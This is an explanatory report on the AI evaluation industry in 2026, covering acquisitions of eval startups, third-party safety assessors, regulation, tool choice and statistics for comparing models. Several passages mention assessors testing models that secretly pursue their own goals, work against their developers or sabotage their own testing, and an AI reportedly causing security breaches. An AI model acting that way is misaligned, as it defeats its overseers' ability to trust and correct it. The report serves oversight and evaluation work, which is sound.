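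Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that worries about security, safety and other behavioural risks were the biggest obstacle to launching AI products, especially at large companies. That fits the idea that testing helps to sell agents. The purchase also suggests that building a good tool is harder than it looks to a vendor. OpenAI already had an evaluation product and far more engineers than Promptfoo, a company of 23 people, but within three months of announcing the deal it was retiring its own product in favour of Promptfoo's.

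The founders promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting many vendors' models. OpenAI appears to have kept the first part of the promise so far. An August 2026 copy of the project's introductory page describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, still open source and under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so OpenAI can't take back the versions it has already released. It could still reserve new features for Frontier or let support for rivals' models fall behind. Customers can check for such a lag by comparing how soon Promptfoo supports new Claude or Gemini models with how soon it supports new OpenAI models.

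Published figures for Promptfoo's users differ in date and in what they count, so they don't necessarily conflict. In July 2025, Promptfoo said that over 30 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, were running its enterprise platform in production. In March 2026, OpenAI and the founders said that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, "rely on" Promptfoo, apparently including teams that use the free version. The Next Web's report of the same deal begins with the older figure, "30-plus". Promptfoo also reported more than 125,000 developers in July 2025, while the founders' March figures were 350,000 who had ever used it and 130,000 active each month.

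All of these numbers come from Promptfoo. The smaller number is a better measure of how many big companies had committed to the product, because a single team trying out the free software is enough to put its employer in the 25%.

### Humanloop and Goodfire

Humanloop sold software for managing prompts and evaluating applications. On August 13, 2025, it told customers that "following our acquisition" it would close the platform on September 8 and that their data would then be permanently inaccessible (Humanloop, 2025). But Tech.co's *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied the company had bought Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, reports that Anthropic hired all three co-founders and several engineers and researchers. Anthropic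 therefore hired people who knew how to build evaluation tools, rather than buying the tool they had built.

Humanloop's customers had 26 days to move their data. Anthropic later gave Workbench users 31 days, and OpenAI gave Evals users about six months. A customer that keeps its test cases, scoring rules and past results in its own files can cope with any of these closures, but one that keeps them only on the provider's platform may have to write its tests again.

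Goodfire would have been a much larger purchase. It develops methods for explaining a model's behavior from its internal workings. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. A companion piece, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, says the talks concerned "a possible acquisition or partnership". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

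A price of $5 billion for Goodfire would have been more than 40 times the higher of Promptfoo's two published valuations. The comparison is loose, because Goodfire's research has uses beyond evaluation and the figure comes from one outlet's reporting of private talks. Still, it fits the view that vendors care most about evaluation when it helps them develop their own models, as does OpenAI's purchase of Neptune, which tracks training runs.

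### Why vendors still hire outsiders

Vendors with large evaluation teams still commission outside work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains why, from the vendors' point of view. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Outsiders can supply expertise that a vendor lacks. A biosecurity specialist may notice that a harmless-looking answer would help someone make a weapon, and an experienced hacker can judge whether an attack would work outside a test. A vendor can hire such people when it needs them instead of keeping a large permanent team for every kind of risk. The forum calls this supplementation. It produces better tests for the vendor's internal use but does not necessarily produce anything that an outsider can check.

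Confirmation means checking the vendor's own work. If a model scores just below the level at which the vendor would call it dangerous, an assessor might rerun those tests. An assessor might also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a model that does well on questions about pathogens may only be good at general microbiology. Or the assessor can check the vendor's reasoning from the results to a release decision for mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But rerunning a test exactly requires a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts, which are often hard to get. And a review of documents shows what a vendor meant to do, which may differ from what it did.

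In other cases the assessor runs its own tests instead of the vendor's. The forum's examples are METR's tests of whether models can do AI research autonomously and Apollo Research's tests for models that secretly pursue their own goals. Such tests can find dangers the vendor didn't think to test for. If they lead to the same conclusion as the vendor's tests, that is stronger evidence than a repeat of the vendor's tests would be.

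The forum describes approaches that various members "used or considered", so its report does not show how often any vendor uses them. The forum also insists that outside assessments complement rather than replace a vendor's internal safety work. That is reasonable, but it is also what one would expect the vendors' own association to say.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training,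 and their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work. OpenAI calls all of this embedded assessment, but Goodfire mostly supplements OpenAI's own work, while Apollo and METR are also checking whether OpenAI is right about its models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that their access terms fall short of what Altman pledged in September.

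Rivals could also serve as outside testers, as in the arrangement described by the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They would bring plenty of expertise but would also have a stake in the results.

### What the rules require

Vendors may also hire evaluators because they promised to or because a rule requires it. The current rules are sometimes described as requiring more than they do.

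Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so a company may have to choose its auditor before the standards are set. An auditor who checks those controls might never test a model. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

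California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* summarised the bill as requiring AI makers to test for catastrophic risks. The law requires large developers to publish their approach to assessing these risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of their assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. They don't have to use third-party evaluators, so a developer that hired none can comply by disclosing that.

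Stricter rules may follow. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. While Senate Bill 53 was still being drafted, a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended, in a draft report that LAist covered, that an independent outside party evaluate advanced models.

The European Union comes closest to requiring vendors to use outside evaluators. Its AI Act makes vendors evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and test them adversarially, but it lets vendors do both themselves. Vendors that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models as well, with two main exceptions. A vendor can skip the outside test if the model is at least about as safe as one that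 has already been through the process, or if the vendor searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, because the Frontier Model Forum thinks that few organisations can do this work. Signing is voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The table sorts the main cases by what the result is for.

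| | Developing a model | A customer's application | Outside assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | Anthropic uses Petri on each new Claude model | Google and Microsoft offer supported tools; Anthropic closed its tool in August 2026 and OpenAI scheduled the end of Evals for November 30 | Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs to make its results more credible |
| Bought | OpenAI bought Neptune and held talks with Goodfire | OpenAI bought Promptfoo; Anthropic hired Humanloop's founders but did not keep its product | None of these deals; an evaluator that a vendor owns is no longer a third party |
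| Hired | Goodfire is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training | Customers usually do the hiring, as Standard Chartered did with PwC | Apollo and METR are assessing OpenAI's models; six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

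## Choosing among open-source tools and startups

The customers who lost OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted tools in 2026 had dozens of replacements to choose from. Nearly all of these tools can run a list of prompts and show a table of scores, so comparing features doesn't help much. It is quicker to start with the decision the test has to inform, because that usually determines what kind of tool to look for. The customer can then compare the few tools of that kind by their licences, where the data goes, who owns them, how well their developers maintain them, and how hard they would be to leave.

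### Start with the decision

To choose a tool, the bank needs a more specific goal than "test the assistant." Suppose it decides to launch the assistant if the assistant completes 95% of routine tasks on all three of three attempts, reveals no account data to the red team, and wrongly refuses fewer than 2% of legitimate requests. The numbers could differ, but to check any rule of this kind, the bank needs a tool that can carry out tool calls on a mock database, repeat each task, and count leaks and refusals separately. This rules out tools that only grade single replies.

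For the launch decision, the bank needs a harness that can run agents, such as Inspect. A developer who has just reworded the assistant's instructions wants to know within minutes whether anything broke, and DeepEval and Promptfoo can run a test set every time the code changes. Ragas is similar to the groundedness and retrieval tests in Microsoft's Foundry, and can help show whether a wrong answer came from the document search or the model. After launch, the bank will want to record live conversations and score a sample of them, which it can do with Langfuse, Phoenix or Braintrust.

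EleutherAI's harness runs more than 60 academic benchmarks, according to *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). A team that has trained a model further can use them to check whether the training damaged the model's general abilities, but they don't test whether an assistant cancels the right card.

Some decisions don't require a tool. To choose which of two models to try first, the bank could look at a published ranking and spend an afternoon reading the models' replies.

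| Tool | Main use | Licence | Owner | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Testing models and agents, including their tool calls | MIT | UK AI Security Institute | Needs engineers, and new releases can break old tests |
| EleutherAI's harness | Comparing models on academic benchmarks | MIT | EleutherAI | Tells a customer little about its own application |
| DeepEval | Scoring outputs whenever the code changes | Apache 2.0 | Confident AI | Many of its scores depend on a model judge |
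| Promptfoo | Comparing prompts and models, and attacking applications | MIT | OpenAI | Its owner sells models |
| Langfuse | Recording and scoring traces | MIT for the core, commercial for some features | ClickHouse | Customers who host it themselves pay extra for audit logs |
| Phoenix | Recording and scoring traces | Elastic License 2.0 | Dynatrace | Not suited to very large volumes of traces |
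| Ragas | Testing applications that search documents | Apache 2.0 | The startup founded as Exploding Gradients | Narrow, and many of its scores depend on a model judge |
| Braintrust | Recording, testing and scoring in one paid product | Proprietary | Braintrust | Nobody else can take over the code if the company changes course |

### Licences

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences that let people sell the code as an online service. Phoenix comes with the Elastic License 2.0, written by the search-software company Elastic. This licence also lets people use, copy and change the code for free, but with three limits, which Antfly, another company that uses the licence, sums up in its *License FAQ*. Users may not offer the software to others as a managed service, get around its licence keys, or remove its legal notices.

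Programmers usually take "open source" to mean the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that reviews licences. Under that definition, a licence may not stop anyone from using the software in a particular line of business. The Elastic licence fails the definition because it stops people from running a business that hosts the software. AboutCode's *Elastic License 2.0*, an entry in a database of software licences, classifies it as "source-available", meaning that people can read the code but cannot use it for every purpose. Arize, which develops Phoenix, calls Phoenix "a fully open-source platform" directly below the name of the licence.

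Day to day, this makes no difference to the bank, which only wants to run Phoenix for its own staff. It would matter if Phoenix's owner lost interest in it, because another company would need the owner's permission to take the code and sell hosting and support. Another company could do that with Langfuse's MIT-licensed code without asking. A consultancy that wanted to run one copy of Phoenix for several banks would probably also need permission from Phoenix's owner.

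A permissive licence may also cover only part of a product. Langfuse says its MIT licence covers tracing, evaluations, prompt management and experiments. However, a customer that self-hosts Langfuse has to buy an Enterprise licence for audit logs, project-level access rights and data retention rules. A bank's compliance department would probably insist on all three, so the bank should get a quote before assuming Langfuse is free.

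### Data, maintenance and the cost of leaving

Traces from the bank's assistant will contain names, balances and complaints, and Sacra lists financial workflows among the hardest data to share with an evaluation company. Running the tool on the bank's own machines (self-hosting) avoids much of this problem. According to Arize's *Self-Hosting*, a self-hosted copy of Phoenix sends nothing to Arize and can run without an outside connection. But Arize's *AI Observability and Evaluation*, the package's description, explains which setting turns off telemetry, the automatic reporting of data about how people use the software. Both statements could be true if the telemetry leaves out prompts and traces. Either way, the bank's engineers can change the setting and block outgoing connections.

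Even a self-hosted tool sends every conversation it grades to a vendor if that vendor's model is the judge. Before launch, the bank can avoid sending real customers' data by testing with invented account holders. After launch, it needs either a judge that runs on its own machines or a vendor it has already approved.

A tool's changelog is a better guide to its maintenance than its popularity because it shows whether anyone is fixing bugs, and which ones. Installation counts also exaggerate popularity. ClickHouse (2026) reports that Langfuse had more than 23 million installations a month, but automated systems often reinstall a package each time they run, so it had far fewer users.

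UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect records 11 releases between October 6 and October 31, 2026, four of them with "breaking changes", which can stop existing tests from working. One October release fixed two scorers that had been giving full marks whenever their text clean-up removed all the text of the correct answer. Another changed the order in which some tests send text and images to a model, with a warning that scores might change.

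Frequent fixes are mostly a good sign, since a fault like the one in the scorers can go unnoticed for years in a tool that nobody maintains. But they also mean that scores from September and November may differ because of changes to Inspect rather than to the model. The bank should use one version of Inspect for any comparison, and retest the old model when it moves to a newer version.

Phoenix had reached version 22.0.1 by November 21, 2026. By convention, the first number goes up when a release may break existing setups, so Phoenix's users have faced many such upgrades. The most recent release of EleutherAI's harness, on May 11, is still labeled "alpha", which normally means unfinished software. The label is misleading, because researchers have used the harness in hundreds of papers.

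How hard it is to leave a tool depends mostly on where the tests and traces are stored. Customers who keep their tests in their own files can move them, as the closures of Humanloop and OpenAI's Evals showed. Switching is also easier if the application sends its traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools can read. Both Langfuse and Phoenix accept it, so the bank could switch from one to the other without rewriting the assistant. The bank would still need to export its old traces and any scores that people had added by hand.

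### What the bank might choose

Inspect is a sensible choice for the launch test because its licence is permissive, it runs on the bank's own machines, and its owner does not sell models. It also comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, though few will be closely related to a bank's card rules. Using Inspect mainly requires time from engineers who can write tests in Python.

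For live conversations, the bank would probably compare self-hosted versions of Phoenix and Langfuse. Phoenix includes all its features for free, which makes it attractive for a trial with a few hundred staff, but a public assistant may produce more traces than it can handle. Langfuse, a competitor, quotes a statement in Arize's own documentation that high volumes of traces need more than Phoenix's databases can provide. Arize, which makes Phoenix, sells a separate product, AX, for that purpose. For the public launch, the bank would therefore compare the price of Langfuse's Enterprise licence with the price of AX.

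Before signing anything, the bank should move 20 of its tests to a second tool and run them there. If an engineer can do this in a day, switching tools later will be easy. If the engineer has to rewrite every test, the bank is much better off learning this from 20 tests than after it has written 2,000.

A smaller organisation with no engineers to spare might reasonably do the opposite and pay for a hosted product such as Braintrust. Sacra's *Vals AI research-driven quality infrastructure* describes Braintrust as selling scored outputs, remote evaluations and deployment options for large companies. The customer would not have to run the software itself, but would have to review Braintrust's security and rely on Braintrust to stay in business.

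### How the companies earn money

Langfuse gives away its core product and charges for hosting it and for extra features that large organisations want. Audit logs cost extra, for example, because large organisations want them and hobbyists don't need them. This arrangement, known as "open core", lets developers try the tool without asking anyone for money, and the company can sell the paid features to their employers later.

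Hosted services often charge by use. Arize's *Flexible Solutions for AI Engineers* lists a plan at $50 a month for up to three users and 100,000 spans. A span is one recorded step in a trace, such as a model call or a tool call. If a typical conversation with the bank's assistant takes ten tool calls and about ten model calls, the plan covers roughly 5,000 conversations a month. Arize deletes the records after 15 days, so the bank couldn't use them to investigate a complaint about a conversation from a month ago. The bank would therefore need the enterprise plan, which has no list price. It would also have to pay for the calls any model judge makes.

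Vals AI sells private benchmarking instead. It works with lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors to write tasks that resemble their jobs, then publishes rankings of how well models do them. It keeps the test sets private and limits the number of runs, according to its lead investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Investing in Vals*). Limiting runs matters because a vendor could learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. If it submitted 100 versions of a model and released the highest scorer, that score would partly reflect luck and how well that version happened to suit the test.

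Vals AI's public rankings mainly serve to attract customers. According to Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*, Vals makes its money from private test suites, from connecting those tests to customers' development systems, and from scoring live outputs. Sacra sees a risk that buyers will get similar rankings from Artificial Analysis or others, and that Vals will lose its best advertisement.

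This business also has costs that a software company can mostly avoid. A benchmark stops being useful once every model does well on it, and someone then has to pay experts to write a new one. In May 2026, Vals replaced CorpFin, a finance benchmark, with a test of building spreadsheet models because CorpFin no longer distinguished the leading language models.

On August 13, 2026, Vals announced that it had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million (Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*). Before that, it had raised only $5 million, in April 2024, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Krishnan, the chief executive, writes that Vals' revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025 and that it has twice as many customers. If the two figures cover similar periods, the average customer now pays about four times as much. Krishnan does not give the revenue, which may still be small.

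### What happens when a tool is sold

On January 16, 2026, the database company ClickHouse announced that it had bought Langfuse. Langfuse's founders had not planned to sell and had offers from investors for a large funding round, but they decided that they could build the product faster inside ClickHouse (Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert (2026), in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*).

Very little changed for users at first. The founders promised the same hosted service, the same support and "no planned changes to licensing". ClickHouse could still release future versions on other terms, but a comparison that Langfuse published after Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize in August still describes Langfuse as MIT-licensed.

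The bigger change is in how the owner makes money. Langfuse stores its traces in ClickHouse's database, and the founders say their previous upgrade introduced thousands of teams to that database. ClickHouse can profit from Langfuse without charging for it, because some of those teams will pay for ClickHouse's main product. ClickHouse therefore has a good reason to keep Langfuse free and fast, but much less reason to make it work with a competitor's database, so a bank that has standardised on a different one shouldn't expect help with that.

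Arize's sale was far larger. On August 13, the same day as the Vals announcement, Dynatrace (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said it would buy Arize for $915 million. About $815 million of that was in cash, and the rest was in share awards for Arize employees who joined Dynatrace, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Dynatrace. Dynatrace had completed the purchase by October 2 (Daws, 2026).

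Phoenix kept its licence, but customers have other concerns. In *Arize AX AI Acquisition & Integration Roadmap for Dynatrace Managed Environments*, a Dynatrace customer writing as Aboud1, who has to keep data on private infrastructure, asked whether Arize's product would run there. Existing Arize customers may worry that they will eventually have to buy Dynatrace as well. The bank should ask any new owner how long it will support the self-hosted version, and get the answer in the contract.

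### Can evaluation startups last?

In *Why eval startups fail*, written in May 2025, Thomas Liao argued that independent evaluation companies keep failing for reasons that are hard to fix. Liao meant companies that work out which models are best and sell that knowledge to developers. The only successes Liao had seen were in safety evaluations.

Part of the problem is that evaluation startups struggle to keep staff. The skills needed to make a good test, especially collecting high-quality data, are also what vendors need to improve their models, and vendors can pay more for them. A successful round of training might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the return on an evaluation is limited by the largest contract the startup can win. Liao gives the example of three researchers who tested agents at the research group Epoch AI and left to found a company that makes training tools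 for agents.

Customers are also scarce. Developers who understand what a ten-point gain on a maths benchmark means can probably run the benchmark themselves, while managers who don't understand it want a working product, not a score. If a startup's benchmark does become popular, vendors start working to raise their scores on it. Liao lists some of their methods, which include hiring the startup's staff and offering free computing in return for better results.

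Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety evaluator Apollo Research, is much more optimistic about a different kind of company. His essay *The case for AGI safety products* argues that some products can make a profit and also make future, far more capable AI safer. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Businesses already want to know when an agent leaks secrets or ignores its instructions. A monitoring system that catches these failures could later be adapted to catch an agent that is deliberately working against its developer. Hobbhahn puts IT security at about 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could grow to a similar share of a much larger market. Ho reached nearly the same figure by the same analogy.

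Paying customers also provide feedback that grants do not, because a company whose monitoring tool misses real failures will lose sales, while a research project can spend years on a problem nobody has. But customers pay for what they need now, and Hobbhahn admits that this can pull a company away from the dangers it set out to reduce. A bank will pay to stop its assistant from promising refunds, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model might sabotage its own testing. Hobbhahn has a stake in the argument, since Apollo is building its own monitoring product.

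The acquisitions of 2026 are evidence against the claim that nobody will pay for evaluation. Dynatrace paid $915 million for Arize, which TechRadar's opinion piece listed among the platforms that customers were bypassing. Arize had 200 employees, according to TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development*, so the price was about $4.6 million per employee. It was also nearly eight times the higher of Promptfoo's two published valuations. Langfuse also sold, and turned down investors to do so.

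However, these companies mostly sell software for running tests and recording traces, while Liao was writing about companies that sell test results. Customers who can write their own tests may still not want to build a system for storing millions of traces. The sales of Arize and Langfuse therefore do little to weaken Liao's argument about customers.

Vals is a fairer test, since it does sell knowledge about which models are best. So is Arena, formerly LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It raised $100 million in 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, according to *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M*. Investors clearly disagree with Liao about these two companies, but Andreessen Horowitz led the Vals round and co-led Arena's, so the two rounds partly reflect one firm's opinion. A high valuation is also a bet on future profits, and neither company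 has shown that it can last.

Sums are much smaller at the lower end of the market, where the company behind DeepEval has raised $3.5 million (Startups.fm's *DeepEval*). *Third-Party Evals*, a talk about the first year of the safety-testing startup Harmony Intelligence, lists four clients: two leading AI companies, a government and a grant maker. That fits Liao's view that safety testing is a niche where a startup can find work, but losing one of the four clients would hurt the company.

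Liao's point about staff looks stronger than it did in 2025. Humanloop's founders went to Anthropic, and Promptfoo's team went to OpenAI. But Vals has tripled its team in six months, so evaluation companies can still recruit, at least when they have just raised money.

Closures are hard to count because failed startups rarely announce them. The best-documented closures of 2026 were of tools made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had plenty of money to keep them running. Langfuse, Promptfoo and Arize all changed owners within ten months, and their products were still available afterwards. A customer choosing a startup's tool should worry more about who will own it when the contract is up for renewal than about whether it will disappear.

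The same deals support only half of Hobbhahn's case, that companies will pay well for tools that monitor and test AI applications. No buyer has shown that these tools also make the most capable models safer, and a tool could sell very well without doing so.

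## Running a test and checking the scores

If the bank picks Inspect for its launch test, an engineer can get a first score quickly by following the tutorial. Whether that score is meaningful depends on a few settings, the number of questions and, if a language model graded the answers, how often it graded them incorrectly.

### One evaluation in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that Apollo Research replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and that METR's evaluations also depend on Inspect. An Inspect test combines a dataset, a solver that produces the answers, and a scorer. AISI's *Tutorial* includes a hacking exercise that uses all the main parts. The model gets a Linux machine, some files and instructions to find a hidden string of text called a flag.

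Each test case in the dataset has a prompt, any files the model needs and a target, which in this exercise is the correct flag. For the bank, a test case would be an account holder's opening message, some mock account records and the state those records should end up in. The bank decides which cases to include and in what proportion. If 150 of its 200 cases are questions about opening hours, the assistant could score well overall and still handle lost cards badly. If the overdraft fee went up last month but nobody updated the targets, an assistant that gives the new fee will be marked wrong.

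The solver covers everything between the prompt and the final answer. For a simple question, it can be a single call to the model. In the hacking exercise, it is an agent loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The user sets the instructions and limits, and the tutorial allows 30 messages and three attempts. Three attempts are reasonable for a puzzle, but a bank that copied this setting could overstate its assistant's ability, because the test would measure whether the assistant cancels the right card within three tries, with a warning after each wrong one. A tight message limit can understate ability by cutting off an assistant that would have succeeded. A tool call and its result usually take two messages, so a case that needs ten tool calls uses 20 messages on those alone.

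The model's shell commands and Python code run in a sandbox, a container isolated from the rest of the machine. Each test case gets its own sandbox, so a file that the model deletes in one case is still there in the next. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that the containers Inspect sets up by default have no network access. A custom configuration replaces that default, so the container can reach the internet unless the new configuration also blocks access. With internet access, the model may look up a published solution, and its score will then partly measure how well it searches.

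The sandbox also isolates only the work that a tool sends to it, because the tool's own code runs outside. If the bank's engineer connects the test assistant to the real card-cancelling tool, the assistant will cancel real cards even when the test uses a sandbox. The engineer has to connect the assistant to a mock database instead.

The scorer in the hacking exercise passes the model if the flag appears anywhere in its answer. That works because a long flag isn't likely to appear by accident. But if the target were "$25" for an overdraft fee, the same scorer would pass "$250". AISI's *Scorers* lists alternatives, including one that compares numbers instead of text and one that requires the whole answer to match the target. The latter would fail "Your fee is $25" because of the extra words. For card cancellations, the bank needs to write a scorer that checks the mock database.

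The bank's launch rule requires success on three attempts out of three, so every case has to run three times. Inspect averages repeated attempts unless the user chooses another method from the list in AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. One method estimates the chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds, which is 98% for an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time on every case. Another estimates the chance that all three succeed, which for the same assistant is the 42% mentioned earlier. Both are correct summaries, but the bank needs the second method to apply its rule.

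### What the log can reveal

Inspect saves a log with the settings, the conversations and the scores. AISI's *Log Files* advises users to check first that the run finished, because an interrupted run also leaves a log. The next check is how many cases the score covers. In an example from AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the model gets one of four cases right and one wrong, scoring crashes on the third, and a model judge gives an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports 50% because it counts only the two that were scored.

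Suppose that in the bank's test 150 cases pass, 30 fail and 20 have no readable verdict. The reported score, which leaves out those 20, is 83%, but it would be 75% if they were all failures. The assistant may well have done worse than average on them, because a long, confused conversation is hard for both the assistant and the judge.

Refusals can also be scored wrongly. When a scorer detects a refusal and labels it as no answer, Inspect counts it as zero by default. That makes sense when an account holder asks to cancel a card, because the model should help. In a test for data leaks, though, a refusal is often the right answer, and the bank's scorer must then count it as a pass.

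Somebody should also read the conversations, because the score won't show that the mock database was down for half the run. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that NAAIMES, the government testing network, agreed on checks such as transcript analysis even for evaluators with limited resources. For very large logs, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, suggests a procedure that uses Inspect's companion software, Scout. With 200 cases, a person can read all the failures and some of the passes. A reader who finds a wrong grade can change it in Inspect, which keeps the old grade, the reader's name and the reason in the log.

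### Two models and 200 questions

Suppose the bank tests two models, A and B, on the same 200 support questions. A passes 168 of them (84%) and B passes 160 (80%).

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 154 | 14 | 168 |
| A fails | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

A is ahead by 4 points, but the bank wants to know whether that lead will hold on the thousands of questions it will get after launch. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between draws.

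For a pass rate p on n questions, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. That gives 2.6 points for A and 2.8 for B. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of 2.6² + 2.8², or about 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it would run from 3.5 points in B's favour to 11.5 in A's.

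But this calculation ignores that A and B answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models, so a draw with many of them would lower both scores without changing the gap much. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each question, which is +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise.

- The average is (14 − 6)/200 = 0.04, which is the 4-point gap.
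- The average of the squares is 20/200 = 0.10, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984.
- The standard error is the square root of 0.0984/200, or about 2.2 points.

The 95% interval now runs from 0.3 points in B's favour to 8.3 in A's. The bank has a much more precise estimate without asking any more questions, but the interval still includes zero.

The exact McNemar test, a paired test, uses only the 20 questions on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 5.8%, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is 11.5%, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. If A alone had passed just one of the six questions that B alone passed, the split would be 15 to 5 and the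 p-value 0.04. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which used the same test to compare models on medical exam questions, warns that significance can depend on a handful of questions.

### What the bank may conclude

The bank can conclude that A did better on these questions and that B is unlikely to be much better in general. The test doesn't establish that A is better in general, or that the two are equally good, since a true gap of 8 points would also fit the data.

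The bank's decision should depend on the price. If A and B cost the same, it can reasonably choose A, because picking the more promising of two options doesn't require a p-value below 0.05. If A costs twice as much, the bank should test both models on more questions first. If the true gap is 4 points and the models keep differing on a tenth of the questions, a test would need about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The bank should also read the 20 questions on which the models differed. If the six that only B got right were about stolen cards and the 14 that only A got right were about opening hours, B may be the better choice.

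Basedash, a business-intelligence software company, considered switching to a model that was 70% cheaper than the one it used. The cheaper model scored 55.9% on the company's benchmark, against 63.1% for the current one. Basedash then worked out that its benchmark could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points, so the 7.2-point difference was not a clear reason to reject the cheaper model. Most of the changes the company makes to its product are worth 1 to 3 points, which is also too small for the benchmark to detect reliably.

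The 2.2-point figure also holds only if the 200 questions are separate. If the bank wrote 40 questions and rephrased each one five times, a model that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the others, so the test provides less information than 200 separate questions would. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. Inspect can make this adjustment if the user labels the groups.

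If a model attempts each of 200 questions five times, the engineer should average the attempts at each question first, then compute the standard error from the 200 averages, rather than treat the attempts as 1,000 separate questions. Repeated attempts reduce the variance, with diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, just to get steadier scores. This changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance.

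The usual formula becomes unreliable with small test sets. If an assistant passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the bank could be certain that the assistant never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that intervals based on this formula were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which Inspect also offers. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

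The bank's launch rule requires the assistant to meet the standard on 95% of routine tasks. If it does so on 96 tasks out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 98%. The bank should decide before the test whether the 95% applies to the score or to the lower end of the interval, because once people know the result, they will favour the reading that gives the outcome they want.

Comparing many models creates more chances for a lucky result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, for instance by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes also compared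 six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 differences were significant before correction, and three were after it. The models are small and old, but the same problem can arise when comparing new models or ten versions of the bank's own instructions.

### How a model judge works

No fixed target can cover every good reply to an angry account holder. A person would need about 33 hours to grade 1,000 replies at two minutes each. A model judge can grade them much faster if somebody tells it what to look for.

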